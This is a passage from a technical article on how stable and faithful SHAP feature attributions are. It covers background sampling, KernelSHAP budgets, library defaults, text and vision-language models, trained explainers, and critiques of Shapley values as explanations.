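| German Credit | 16 | up to 1,024 of 65,536 | 28% | 4% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 | all 1,024 | 49% | 43% |

Each percentage is a share of run pairs. Hwang and colleagues set a threshold for disagreement by simulating random changes to a ranking. Replacing a single feature in the top three was enough to exceed it, so the fourth column counts the pairs whose top three differed by at least one feature.

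The same runs looked almost identical when compared by the distance between their score vectors, and the share of pairs above the threshold rounded to 0% everywhere. However, the threshold was very lenient. It is the typical distance between two random splits of a total of 0.4 among the features, which is about 0.125 for ten features by the study's formula. On Give Me Some Credit, runs with random backgrounds averaged only 0.006 to 0.010 from the scores for the full training data. The 0% is therefore weak evidence of stability. The changes in ranking are more informative because they do not depend on an assumed scale.

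The model gave one loan applicant in the German Credit data a 94% probability of being a bad risk, and the applicant's top three features differed between any two of the five runs. The score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from 2nd to 11th. This applicant is an extreme case. For the median applicant, three features were in the top three in at least four runs.

Hwang and colleagues caution that they did not control every source of randomness. Their seed determined the background rows, but KernelSHAP's subset seed setting has no effect when it samples subsets, so they do not attribute all the disagreement to the background. This limitation matters mainly for German Credit, because the budget covered every subset on the other three datasets.

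The results with the whole training set as the background support this reading. The disagreement disappeared on Diabetes, but on German Credit 9 to 13% of pairs still had different top three features for the two neural networks, most likely because of the sampled subsets.

Increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 rows reduced top-three disagreement on Give Me Some Credit from 49% to 19%. The number of model evaluations rises in proportion to the number of rows, so with 1,024 subsets, explaining one applicant takes about 100,000 evaluations with 100 rows and 1.6 million with 1,600. Even with 100 rows, one round of explanations for the 9,000 test cases took about 24 hours on an L40S GPU.

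A single run is enough to estimate the error from sampling background rows. The scores for a background are the average of the scores for its individual rows, so the spread across rows gives a standard error. Merrick and Taly (2019) use this approach in *The Explanation Game*, where they explain an output by comparing the input with a set of reference inputs and put confidence intervals on the scores. He, Baratalipour and Samiei (2021) found in *Addressing Stability in Classifier Explanations* that random sampling made explanations unstable, and they reduced the instability by averaging the model's output over varied values of some features.

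### Steady scores in the wrong place

Summarising the background instead of sampling it also reduces the variation. K-Means clustering groups similar rows and uses the centre of each group as a background row. Runs agreed with one another far more closely with K-Means backgrounds than with random ones.

The K-Means runs agreed with each other, but their scores differed from the reference, which Hwang and colleagues computed using the full training data. On Give Me Some Credit, K-Means scores were 0.026 to 0.051 from the reference on average, three to eight times as far as scores from random rows. The top three features differed from the reference in 78 to 90% of comparisons.

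The comparison is clearest for the decision tree, where the top three differed from the reference in 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random rows. For the neural networks, the sampled runs and the reference sometimes gave different model outputs, by up to 0.22, which may explain part of the distance between them.

A model's output for an average row generally differs from its average output over all the rows. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with debts above 50 and 0 otherwise, and half of the background rows have debts of 0 and half have debts of 100. The average output is 0.5, but the output for a single central row with a debt of 50 is 0. Using a hundred cluster centres instead of one central row reduces this error, but the error is nearly the same in every run, so averaging runs cannot remove it.

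Hwang and colleagues also tested two less drastic ways of choosing the rows. One of them, CTE, picks real rows that together resemble the full dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, it reduced the share of pairs with different leading features from 43% to 32%.

### Which of these results apply to text

When SHAP is applied to text, removed tokens are usually replaced with a fixed padding token. This works like a background with a single row, so every run uses the same replacement and there is no background noise. The scores describe the model relative to that replacement only. Results about the number of background rows therefore do not apply to a BERT classifier when padding replaces the removed tokens.

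Replacement values add randomness if a language model fills the gaps with plausible words, because each filling is then a random draw. The nearest comparison is a small test on the Diabetes data, in which Hwang and colleagues estimated conditional SHAP values five times for each test case, using replacements that fit the remaining features. The top three features were the same in 84% of run pairs, compared with 77% for the ordinary method, which uses random rows. The two estimators also had different settings in other respects, so the test does not show that fitting replacements make scores steadier.

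Tests on tables with about ten features also give little evidence about the noise from sampling subsets, which is the main source of noise in a long text. The study's test on heart-rhythm records is closer to a long text, with 278 features and a budget of 1,024 subsets, fewer than four per feature. The leading feature differed in 34 to 38% of run pairs, and the top three differed in 78 to 84%. The software kept only ten features in each explanation, and two runs typically shared about five.

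That test mixes subset noise with background noise, but the result fits the low agreement between BERT runs with few subsets per token.

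## How published studies handle long inputs

Common software defaults and recent studies of language models use between 1 and 25 model evaluations per token, usually in a single run. At 25 per token, a 100-token review takes about 2,500 evaluations. In Yang and colleagues' tests, two KernelSHAP runs on the same review, each with 2,000 subsets, produced token rankings with a correlation of only 0.37.

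### Budgets in two lines of research

A language model can answer a question and then explain its answer in words, but the explanation may have little to do with how it reached the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced a measure called CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to the answer and to the explanation:

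1. Estimate the attribution map of the answer from $2p+1$ random subsets of the prompt's $p$ tokens.
2. Do the same for every token of the explanation.
3. Divide each map by the sum of its absolute scores, and average the explanation's maps into one.
4. Report the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they are proportional, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

They applied this to 11 language models on five tasks, with 100 inputs per task, and each input took about four minutes. *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024) extends the method to models that also read images, and describes $2p+1$ subsets as common practice. Each input took 7 minutes on an A40 graphics processor, or 25 minutes for the models with the longest image inputs.

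TokenSHAP evaluates the $p$ leave-one-out subsets and a random share of the rest. Horovicz and Goldshmidt define a subset's value as the similarity between the model's answers to the shortened and full prompts, based on the words the two answers share. A token's score is the average value of the subsets that contain it minus the average value of those that do not.

These plain averages give every subset the same weight, whereas the Shapley value gives every subset size the same weight. With all eight subsets of "not very good", the TokenSHAP rule gives −4.5, 0 and 1, while the Shapley values are −4.67, −0.17 and 0.83. Game theorists call the average that weights all subsets equally the Banzhaf value. In a 100-token prompt, 96% of all subsets contain between 40 and 60 tokens, so random subsets would mostly measure a token's effect when about half the prompt is missing.

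A fixed share of all subsets is also impossible to evaluate at that length, since even a billionth of them is about $10^{21}$. This leaves the 100 leave-one-out subsets, which can miss important words entirely. In the earlier review where any one of 20 words of praise is enough for an output of 1, leaving out a single word never changes the output, so every word would score 0. (The published pseudocode caps the total at $p$ subsets and so never adds random ones, but this is probably a misprint.)

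### Software defaults

The SHAP library's KernelSHAP routine evaluates $2p+2{,}048$ subsets by default, and Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documentation gives the same default for the company's Alibi library. Because the 2,048 is fixed, longer texts get fewer subsets per token, about 22 for a 100-token text and about four for a 1,000-token text.

The library's permutation routine draws 10 random orderings by default in its older interface and runs each one forwards and in reverse. Captum draws 25 and doesn't reverse them. It treats every number in the input as a separate feature unless the user supplies a mask that groups them. BERT represents each token by 768 numbers, so without a mask a 100-token text would have 76,800 features.

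| Method | Budget for $p$ tokens | Evaluations for 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| TokenSHAP | $p$, plus a share of the other subsets | 100 or more |
| CC-SHAP | $2p+1$ subsets | 201 |
| SHAP library, permutation | 10 orderings and their reverses | 2,020 |
| SHAP library, KernelSHAP | $2p+2{,}048$ subsets | 2,248 |
| Captum, permutation | 25 orderings | about 2,500 |

None of these budgets depends on how much the scores vary. Some R packages do take this into account. *permshap* computes exact values for up to eight features. For more features, it keeps sampling until the values are precise enough and reports their standard errors. According to its *general usage* guide, shapr stops when the standard deviation of every score is below 2% of the range of the scores, and sets no upper limit on the number of subsets. Covert and Lee suggested 1%, which takes four times as many samples. The SHAP library's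 permutation routine can also calculate error bounds, but the option is off by default.

### Ten scores and ninety zeros

Since version 0.47.0, KernelSHAP in the SHAP library has by default kept only ten features and given all others a score of zero, which matters for long texts. It selects the ten with a lasso, a regression that penalises non-zero coefficients, and then fits their scores without the penalty. Earlier versions used a statistical criterion to choose the number of features when the sample covered less than a fifth of all subsets.

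The lasso's choice of ten tokens is random, although their scores look precise because ten scores are easy to fit to 2,248 subsets. In the review with 20 interchangeable words of praise, each word has a Shapley value of 0.05. If the lasso selects ten of them, their scores must add up to 1, so they average 0.1, twice the exact value. The other ten get 0, like the neutral words. If a second run selects its ten independently, the two runs share only five words on average.

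The zeros can also make two runs look more alike than they are. In a 100-token text, at least 80 tokens get zero in both runs, even if the runs select no tokens in common. Anyone studying rank stability should turn the selection off or compare only the selected tokens.

### A single run with 201 evaluations

Parcalabescu and Frank describe their sampling only as Monte Carlo, so it is unclear how they turn the outputs into scores. If they use KernelSHAP's regression, then with $p = 100$ tokens, $2p+1$ subsets give 201 equations for 99 free unknowns. About half of the equations are needed to determine the scores, so the variance is about twice what the $1/m$ rule predicts.

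The size of the error depends on how well additive scores describe the model. Let $\tau$ be the typical gap between the model's output for a subset and the sum of its tokens' exact scores. For $n$ tokens and $m$ random subsets, the standard error of a score is roughly

$$\frac{\tau}{\sqrt{d\,(m-n)}},$$

where $d$ is half the probability that a subset contains exactly one of two given tokens. For 100 tokens, $d$ is about 0.097. Suppose that $\tau$ is 0.05 and that the exact scores have a standard deviation of 0.01 across the tokens. With 201 subsets, the standard error is 0.016, which is larger than the typical difference between tokens. Two runs would correlate at about 0.28, and each would correlate at about 0.53 with the exact values.

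With 2,248 subsets, the standard error falls to 0.0035 and the correlation between runs rises to 0.89. Averaging small runs would also work, but for two averages to correlate at 0.9, each needs 23 runs of 201 subsets, or about 4,600 evaluations. A single regression needs about 2,400 to reach the same correlation.

The budget of $2p+1$ also fits a method that runs through one ordering of the tokens and then its reverse, which takes $2p+1$ evaluations according to ModelOriented, a group that develops explanation software. If CC-SHAP works this way, each score is the average of two changes in output. When three or more tokens interact, a word's effect can vary across orderings even after this averaging. If that effect has a standard deviation of 0.05, the score has a standard error of 0.035 when the two changes are uncorrelated and 0.011 when their correlation is −0.9. Both errors are larger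 than the assumed spread of 0.01 between tokens.

### Averages over many inputs

A noisy map can still contribute to a precise average. Suppose we want a word's typical score across many prompts, and its exact score varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.01. With the regression errors above, there are two ways to spend 20,100 evaluations:

| Prompts | Subsets per prompt | Standard error of one map's score | Standard error of the average |
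|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 201 | 0.016 | 0.0019 |
| 10 | 2,010 | 0.0037 | 0.0034 |

Spreading the samples over many prompts gives a poor attribution map for each prompt but a better average than concentrating them on a few, because it also averages out the differences between prompts. A small budget per prompt is therefore sensible for studying general tendencies, as long as the errors average to zero.

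Studies that repeat their runs often report the spread of an average over many inputs rather than of a single map. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated their language-model tests three times for 7 of the 11 models, on a task of picking the sentence that contradicts common sense. The CC-SHAP score varied very little, which they attribute to the input contributions being almost equal between runs. But each score they compared was a mean over 100 inputs. If the errors are independent, the mean has a tenth of the standard error of a single input's score, so it would be steady even if individual maps changed a lot. The image study also repeated two tasks three times and reported the spread the same way. Chen and Guo's 30 repeated calculations for each company filing are an exception.

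Averaging over inputs does not remove the effect of noise from every summary. Noise in two maps lowers their cosine similarity even if the exact maps are identical. If the answer's and the explanation's maps each have independent noise at the level above, and positive and negative scores roughly balance, their similarity would be about 0.28 instead of 1, and averaging over 100 prompts would still give about 0.28. The mean CC-SHAP scores in the language-model study range from −0.37 to 0.35, so some of the low values may come from sampling noise. Noise shrinks the score towards zero without changing its sign, so the finding that chat models tend to score higher than their base versions is less affected. Repeating a few prompts with ten times as many samples would show how much noise affects the scores.

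In the image study, Parcalabescu and Frank also measured the text's share of the total absolute score. They chose the image patch size to match the length of the text, so the text made up around half of the tokens or somewhat more. Sampling noise pulls the text's share of the score towards this fraction. When models answered questions about photographs, the share was 85% to 97%. Noise would have lowered these figures, so it cannot explain why they are so high.

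Averages within one input can be reliable too. *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly a vision-language model follows the answer it would give without seeing the image. The score combines the average Shapley value of the question's tokens with the average for regions of the image. Across test inputs, this score correlated at 0.994 or more between KernelSHAP runs of 200 and 1,500 subsets.

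The scores of individual tokens were much less certain. In a test on 32 inputs with about 25 players each, the researchers looked for pairs of players with nearly the same effect on every subset tested. Such players should have nearly equal scores, but their estimates from 1,500 subsets differed by 0.4 of the standard deviation of all the scores in that input. Some of this difference arises because the paired players' effects were allowed to differ slightly.

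### Treating groups of tokens as players

One way to reduce the computation for long inputs is to use fewer players, such as sentences instead of words. A text of ten sentences has only 1,024 subsets of sentences, so evaluating them all takes 17 seconds at 60 evaluations a second and gives exact values without sampling. These scores measure how much each sentence matters, but not how much each word does. A sentence's score also usually differs from the sum of its words' Shapley values. In "not very good", the exact values of "very" and "good" add up to 0.67, but "very good" as a single player has a score of 1.

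A hierarchy of groups can give word scores as well. PartitionSHAP, a routine in the SHAP library, takes a tree that divides the text into chunks, the chunks into smaller ones, and so on down to single tokens. It computes Owen values, which average a token's effect only over orderings that keep each group together. Of the six orderings in the table for "not very good", grouping "very good" excludes the two in which "not" comes between the other words, and grouping "not very" excludes the two in which "good" does.

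| Scores | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | −4.67 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| Owen values with "very good" as a group | −5 | 0 | 1 |
| Owen values with "not very" as a group | −4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Both sets of Owen values are exact, but the score of "good" is twice as high with one tree as with the other.

Treating distant tokens as blocks reduces the number of evaluations. A balanced tree over 128 tokens has seven levels, so for any one token the rest of the text forms seven blocks, each either entirely present or entirely absent. This gives $2^7=128$ contexts per token and 16,384 token-context combinations in total, which require at most 32,768 evaluations, or about nine minutes at 60 a second. This is consistent with SHAP's *Exact explainer* documentation, which states that the number of evaluations for a balanced tree grows with the square of the number of features.

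With a smaller budget, PartitionSHAP may stop before it reaches single tokens and give one score to a whole chunk, which leaves no way to rank the words inside it. SHAP's *Partition explainer* documentation recommends this grouping for text and images, where it makes sense to credit neighbouring tokens together, but warns that it can be undesirable for tables.

TextGenSHAP, which James Enouen and colleagues published in 2024, attributes answers to questions about long documents hierarchically, first to passages, then to sentences and words. Combined with other techniques for speeding up language models, this reduced the time for an explanation from hours to minutes. Passage-level attributions are often enough for such questions, since the reader mainly wants to know which passage the model relied on.

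Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues group image patches into larger regions. They tested three groupings, with between 12 and about 71 image players. All three produced nearly the same ranking of inputs by overall score (rank correlations of 0.987 to 0.991). This is good evidence that the overall score does not depend much on the grouping, but the comparison did not test the scores of individual regions.

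### Training a model to predict the scores

The second way to avoid the heavy computation is to estimate the scores carefully for a set of training texts and train another model to predict them. Sampling is then needed only once, for the training texts, and explaining a new text takes one or a few passes.

Yang and colleagues trained an explainer for their BERT classifiers on 5,000 texts, and it was up to 60 times as fast as sampling. A run of 25 orderings took 184 seconds per Yelp review, so producing such estimates for 5,000 training reviews would take about 256 hours of computing. With a 60-fold speed-up, the explainer would save that much time after about 5,100 more reviews, not counting the time needed to train it.

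Seq2SHAP, from Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues' 2026 study, is a small transformer that explains vision-language models. It uses activations from the model's middle layer to predict a score for every token. It was trained to match KernelSHAP estimates from 512 subsets per input, drawn in complementary pairs. The table compares its overall scores with those from 1,500 subsets on two sets of yes/no or true/false questions about images. Its training data included no POPE questions.

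| Method | Seconds per input | Correlation on POPE | Correlation on VLind-Bench-LP |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 1,500 subsets | 23.37 | reference | reference |
| KernelSHAP, 850 subsets | 13.42 | 0.9988 | 0.9990 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 subsets | 3.30 | 0.9940 | 0.9955 |
| Seq2SHAP | 0.13 | 0.9887 | 0.9914 |

Seq2SHAP is 187 times as fast as the reference and slightly less accurate than the fastest sampling run. The training set has almost 10,000 inputs, so computing its targets took about 5 million passes, or roughly 22 hours at the speed of the sampling runs in the table. Compared with 200-subset runs, Seq2SHAP makes up that time after about 25,000 inputs.

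The correlations measure only the overall score, a single number per input, and the reference is also an estimate. The check on 32 inputs comes closest to testing individual tokens. On these inputs, Seq2SHAP's scores for players with almost no effect were about as close to zero as KernelSHAP's. Its scores for nearly interchangeable players differed by half as much as KernelSHAP's. Seq2SHAP may have learned to ignore sampling noise, but an explainer that gave similar scores to all similar-looking tokens would also do well on the interchangeable players.

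Training an explainer on noisy estimates can reduce noise. If the estimates are right on average, an explainer trained to minimise squared error learns that average, and the errors in individual estimates partly cancel. Training does not remove a bias that all the estimates share. For example, if the estimates came from the SHAP library with its default of ten non-zero scores, the explainer would learn to give most tokens scores near zero.

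SHAP zero, which Darin Tsui and colleagues introduced in 2024 for models of DNA and other biological sequences, uses one initial set of model evaluations to find an approximate formula for the model. It then applies the formula to every new sequence, without training an explainer. The formula is a sum of terms that each depend on a few positions, and the Shapley values come from splitting each term's contribution equally among its positions. A sequence of 20 DNA letters has about $10^{12}$ possible versions, but a formula limited to single positions and pairs has only 1,771 coefficients. SHAP zero uses a sparse Fourier transform to find the largest terms without fixing the groups of positions in advance or evaluating every sequence. The approach works well if a small number of terms accounts for most of the model's behaviour. If the search misses an important term, the error affects every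 sequence in which that term matters.

Learned explainers and fitted formulas always give the same scores for the same input, so agreement between runs doesn't show that the scores are right. An explainer that learned to give "not" a negative score in every text would score it wrongly in "not bad", and every run would repeat the error. Its scores could still have the right sum. Seq2SHAP, for example, shifts its scores to match the sum to within about one part in ten million.

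The randomness is now in the training, so repeating a run means training the explainer again with new estimates and a new seed. Two such explainers could agree and still share an error they learned from the same kind of targets. A more direct test would be to compare the explainer's token scores with those from sampling runs that use many samples, on texts outside the training set.

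## Errors that repeated sampling does not remove

Averaging many runs brings an attribution map closer to the exact Shapley values of the chosen value function, apart from the bias that very small regressions introduce. It does not improve the value function, so if masking tokens misrepresents how the model works, more runs only give a more precise estimate of the misleading values.

### Agreement, accuracy and faithfulness

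Runs agree when different seeds give similar scores. A map is accurate when it is close to the exact Shapley values, and faithful when its scores match what the model uses to produce its output. A map can have any of these properties without the others. For example, suppose a program scoring the phrase "not very good" has a fixed seed and always draws the same two orderings, "not, very, good" and "not, good, very".

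| Scores | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-seed run | −1 | −0.5 | −2.5 |
| Exact Shapley values | −4.67 | −0.17 | 0.83 |
| What the word adds to the other two | −9 | −1 | −3 |

The fixed-seed runs agree perfectly, but they are inaccurate and make "good" look more important than "not". The exact values correct this ranking. They also give "good" a positive score, although deleting it from the full text raises the output from −4 to −1. The fixed-seed run has the right sign for this text only by luck. The exact value of 0.83 is still correct as an average over contexts, half of which do not contain "not".

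Two runs may both be within 0.001 of the exact SHAP values and still rank tokens with nearly equal values in different orders.

Accuracy has one definition for each value function, but faithfulness depends on what the reader wants to know. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) compares several meanings of "this feature is irrelevant". It may mean that the model's function never depends on the feature, that the feature adds no information beyond the others, or that changing it has no causal effect on the outcome. The paper points out that a conclusion can be stable and still concern the wrong kind of relevance. Similarly, repeated runs of tabular explanations with K-Means backgrounds agreed with each other but missed the reference scores.

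### Masked texts that the model never saw in training

About half of the inputs that permutation sampling feeds to a model have more than half of their tokens masked. A classifier trained on complete reviews may give arbitrary outputs for reviews with padding scattered through them, because its training data contained nothing like them, but these outputs still count towards the scores.

Suppose a classifier assigns 0.95 to a glowing review and, for no good reason, 0.9 to a text made only of padding. The SHAP values must add up to the difference, 0.05, so the words of praise can have large positive values only if other words have negative ones. If the padding had received 0.5, the values would add up to 0.45.

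A conditional value function replaces removed words with plausible ones instead of padding, but it can credit words that the model ignores. Suppose "Michelin" always appears next to "star" in the reviews and the classifier uses only "star", which raises its output by 1. With padding, "star" gets 1 and "Michelin" gets 0. With plausible replacements, "star" is filled back in whenever "Michelin" is kept alone, so each word gets 0.5.

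*Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises a disagreement over whether the interventional or the conditional version is better. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommended the interventional version for almost all uses because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland preferred the conditional version for risk management because unrealistic inputs can give highly correlated features implausibly large scores. The two versions give the same scores only when the features are independent, and the words in a sentence depend on each other.

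### The choice of replacement token

Yang and colleagues say that replacing absent tokens with padding is common. Other options are to use the mask token from BERT's training, insert a neutral word, or delete the token. Each choice defines a different value function, with its own exact SHAP values.

With padding, the earlier outputs for "not good" give "not" a score of −4 and "good" a score of 1. Suppose a different filler lowers the output for "not" alone from −1 to −3 and changes nothing else. The scores become −5 and 2. Averages over repeated runs would converge to 1 for "good" with the first filler and 2 with the second, and the standard errors would not reflect this difference.

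Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2025) point out another limit of a fixed replacement in *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores*. The scores depend only on inputs that mix the original values with the replacements, so the model's behaviour on other values does not affect them. If a classifier treats "good" like padding, "good" gets a score of 0, even if changing it to "awful" would flip the label.

### Words that carry the same information

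In the earlier review, 20 interchangeable words of praise share a credit of 1, so each gets 0.05. If the review also contains the word "dessert", which raises the output by 0.1 regardless of the other words, "dessert" ranks first, although the praise as a whole accounts for ten times as much of the output. More sampling makes this ranking more certain. A reader who looks only at the top few tokens would miss the main reason for the prediction.

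Under Raskutti and colleagues' definitions, a word can be relevant in one sense and irrelevant in another. If two words always appear together and carry information about the label, each is relevant in the sense that it carries that information, but irrelevant in the sense that it adds nothing once the other is known. Repeating the runs does not settle which sense the attributions should reflect.

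### Word order

The Shapley formula averages over the orders in which tokens become visible to the model, but each token keeps its position in the input. Shapley values therefore cannot separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. *OrdShap* (Hill, Hill and colleagues, 2025) separates the two effects by also evaluating the model on rearranged inputs.

In one example, a player draws items from a pile. A hat is worth 3 if the player draws it after a bag and nothing otherwise. The sequence of three hats, a bag and two right-hand gloves is worth 0, because the hats come before the bag and the gloves do not form a pair. Every subset in the original order is also worth 0, so every Shapley value is 0, although the hats and the bag would be valuable if the bag came first.

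OrdShap calculates a score for each token at each position, averaging the token's effect over all subsets and over all arrangements of the other tokens. For the shorter sequence "hat, bag", the scores are:

| Item | Score in position 1 | Score in position 2 | Average | Change per position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hat | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Bag | 1.5 | 0 | 0.75 | −1.5 |

When the bag comes first, the hat adds 3 if the bag is visible and 0 if it is masked, which averages 1.5. The "average" column measures the importance of the item itself, and the last column measures the importance of its position. Ordinary Shapley values are 0 for both items.

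Hill and colleagues applied the method to a model that reads a patient's tests and medications in sequence and predicts whether the hospital stay will last at least three days. For one patient, the model predicted a shorter stay, but it often predicted a longer one when the same entries were in a different order.

For a text of 100 tokens, the method must estimate 10,000 position scores, and sampling the arrangements adds further error. Shuffling the words of a sentence also produces inputs unlike the training data, so the method seems better suited to medical records, whose entries could plausibly have come in another order, than to ordinary prose.

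### Exact scores that mislead

Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues, who work on explanations with logical guarantees, have argued since 2023 that even exact SHAP scores can mislead about which features matter. Létoffé and colleagues' 2025 paper illustrates this with a model of two yes/no features:

| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

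The input being explained is the last row. When feature 1 is 1, the output is 1 whatever the value of feature 2, so feature 1 alone decides the prediction. The value function averages the output over all rows that match the features kept. The average is 0.75 with neither feature, 1 with only feature 1, 1.25 with only feature 2, and 1 with both. Feature 1 adds 0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, so its score is 0. Feature 2 adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its score is 0.25.

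Averaging repeated runs would make this error worse in one respect. A single random ordering gives feature 1 a score of 0.25 or −0.25, which at least suggests that the feature has some effect, but the average over many runs is close to zero.

The same problem occurs in models larger than this example. The critics call a feature relevant if it belongs to some minimal set of features whose values guarantee the prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that, for any number of features from three up, there are yes/no functions for which an irrelevant feature gets a non-zero score, and others for which a relevant feature gets a score of zero. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can get the largest score.

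Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled*, show how easy such cases are to construct. If the first two outputs in the table are $1-6\alpha$ and $1+2\alpha$, feature 1 scores 0 and feature 2 scores $\alpha$. Feature 2's undeserved score can therefore be arbitrarily large, even though both outputs are for cases where feature 1 differs from its value in the input being explained.

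Fixed replacement values, such as padding, do not avoid the problem. Létoffé and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs 1 if feature 1 is present. If feature 1 is absent, the model outputs 2 when feature 2 is present and 0 when it is not. With both present, feature 1 gets a SHAP value of 0 and feature 2 gets 1.

### Blaming the value function

*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) took the view that Shapley values would not deserve trust as explanations if one could prove that they rank features inadequately. The main reply is that the fault lies in the value function. The Shapley formula only divides up whatever the value function assigns to each subset. Marques-Silva and his co-authors now accept this themselves, and their 2025 papers keep the formula and replace the value function with

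$$v_a(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if the features in } S \text{ guarantee the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

In the table example, feature 1 guarantees the prediction and feature 2 does not, so their scores are 1 and 0. Létoffé and colleagues prove that under this value function a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

The original scores are also defensible. The average output over the four rows is 0.75 and the output for the input is 1, so SHAP divides a difference of 0.25 between the two features. Learning that feature 1 is present raises the expected output if feature 2 is still unknown and lowers it by the same amount if feature 2 is known. These two changes average to zero, so zero is the correct SHAP score for feature 1. But it is wrong as a measure of which feature settled the prediction, which is probably how people read a heat map. The critics are therefore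 right about a common way of reading SHAP scores, even though the scores are correct for their value function.

The new value function has problems with long texts. If changing any single word could flip the label, only the complete text guarantees the prediction, so each token in a 100-token text gets a score of 0.01. Computing the scores is also NP-hard for some logical circuits whose ordinary SHAP scores can be computed in polynomial time.

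The critics' software, nuSHAP, makes the calculation practical by checking the guarantee only against a sample of inputs. If that sample consists of other texts, hardly any will have the same word in the same place, so a single word can seem to guarantee the prediction because the sample contains no counterexample.

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, compared the rankings from nuSHAP and the SHAP library on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. Their measure of overlap concentrates on the top five features and runs from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 on iris, which has four features, but 0.05 on a dataset with 85 features and 0.00 on the digits. They conclude that the rankings are essentially unrelated, which is too strong for iris but fits the larger datasets. Low overlap means that the choice of value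 function strongly affects the rankings, but it doesn't show which ranking is more useful.

A simpler change replaces the model's output with 1 when it matches the original prediction and 0 when it does not. In the 2025 paper, Létoffé and colleagues tried this on six small decision trees from their earlier counterexamples. The SHAP library had scored an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of 112 inputs, and the change removed all 43 errors. They note that the change does not rule out such errors in general.

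### Deleting the top-ranked tokens

A common test of faithfulness deletes the tokens with the highest scores and measures how much the model's performance falls. A larger fall means the model relies more on those tokens. Yang and colleagues masked the top 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens in their 500 Yelp reviews and 500 MNLI sentence pairs. Accuracy fell least with rankings from KernelSHAP with 200 subsets, more with their trained explainer, and still more with KernelSHAP at 2,000 or 8,000 subsets and with permutation sampling at 25 orderings.

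Larger budgets therefore do improve faithfulness by this measure, at least when the initial estimate is as noisy as one from 200 subsets. However, the test masks tokens, as the value function does, so it measures how well a method predicts the model's response to masked text and would not detect different behaviour on natural text. Redundant words also distort the test. In the review with 20 words of praise, masking the top 5% of the 100 tokens does not change the model's output, even if the ranking is exact.

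Yang and colleagues also tested whether the scores help adapt a classifier trained on MNLI to judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. They adapted it with a second model, called a calibrator, whose inputs included the explanation scores. The calibrator's accuracy was 67.3% when all the scores were the same constant, 67.4% with KernelSHAP scores from 2,000 subsets and 68.0% with scores from the trained explainer. With 2,000 test pairs, an accuracy near 67% has a standard error of about one percentage point, so these results are weak evidence that the scores help.

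### Deletion tests with retraining

Liu and colleagues avoid masked inputs by retraining the model after each deletion. They rank the features of a whole dataset instead of the tokens of one text. The value of a subset is the performance of a model trained on those features alone. They remove features from the top of the ranking and add up the performance losses, weighting each loss 0.8 times as much as the one before. The table gives the scores for a gradient-boosted tree model (LightGBM) and a neural network (TabM). Higher is better, and scores are comparable only within a column.

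| Method | Material strength, LightGBM | Material strength, TabM | Income, LightGBM | Income, TabM | Crime, LightGBM | Crime, TabM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | 0.532 | 0.491 | 0.070 | 0.054 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Owen sampling with leverage weights | 0.532 | 0.493 | 0.073 | 0.054 | 0.201 | 0.241 |
| Leverage SHAP | 0.508 | 0.490 | 0.070 | 0.054 | 0.191 | 0.199 |
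| SHAP library, sampling | 0.436 | 0.449 | 0.062 | 0.046 | 0.148 | 0.159 |
| ShapG | 0.502 | 0.499 | 0.057 | 0.038 | 0.203 | 0.238 |
| CIS | 0.352 | 0.384 | 0.061 | 0.043 | 0.171 | 0.232 |

Liu and colleagues developed Owen sampling with leverage weights. ShapG limits the calculation to groups of correlated features, and CIS scores each feature by its individual performance plus an equal share of the remainder.

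Liu and colleagues could compute the exact Shapley ranking in four settings. It was the best of all the methods tested in only one of them, the strength data with LightGBM, and was 2% to 5% behind the best score in the other three. They conclude that closeness to the exact Shapley values and faithfulness under deletion are separate criteria. Their own method, which does not target the Shapley values, did at least as well as the exact values in every setting but one, where it was 0.0001 behind.

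The comparison between exact values and Leverage SHAP, which estimates them, also gives a rough limit on what more sampling could achieve. On the strength data, Leverage SHAP scored 0.024 worse than the exact values with LightGBM and 0.001 worse with TabM. On the income data, it matched them. Estimating the exact values without error would have improved its score by at most 5% on these tests.

Changing the value function made a larger difference. On the strength data with LightGBM, TreeSHAP, KernelSHAP and the SHAP library's sampling method all scored 0.436. TreeSHAP took 0.11 seconds, so it must have explained the predictions of one trained model instead of retraining the model for each subset. The other two probably did the same. TreeSHAP uses no sampling, so extra samples could not have closed the gap to 0.532.

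These results come from tables with 11 to 121 features, and Liu and colleagues leave text to future work. Another limitation is that retraining measures how much information the remaining features give a new model, whereas someone explaining a prediction wants to know what the existing model used. If two columns are identical, removing one and retraining does not reduce performance, even if the original model used only that column.

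Nobody appears to have measured whether averaging several runs improves faithfulness. Averaging permutation runs should help as much as one longer run, but averaging small KernelSHAP runs may not, because they share a bias on long texts. Someone could test this by averaging the five runs that Yang and colleagues made for each text and repeating the masking test.
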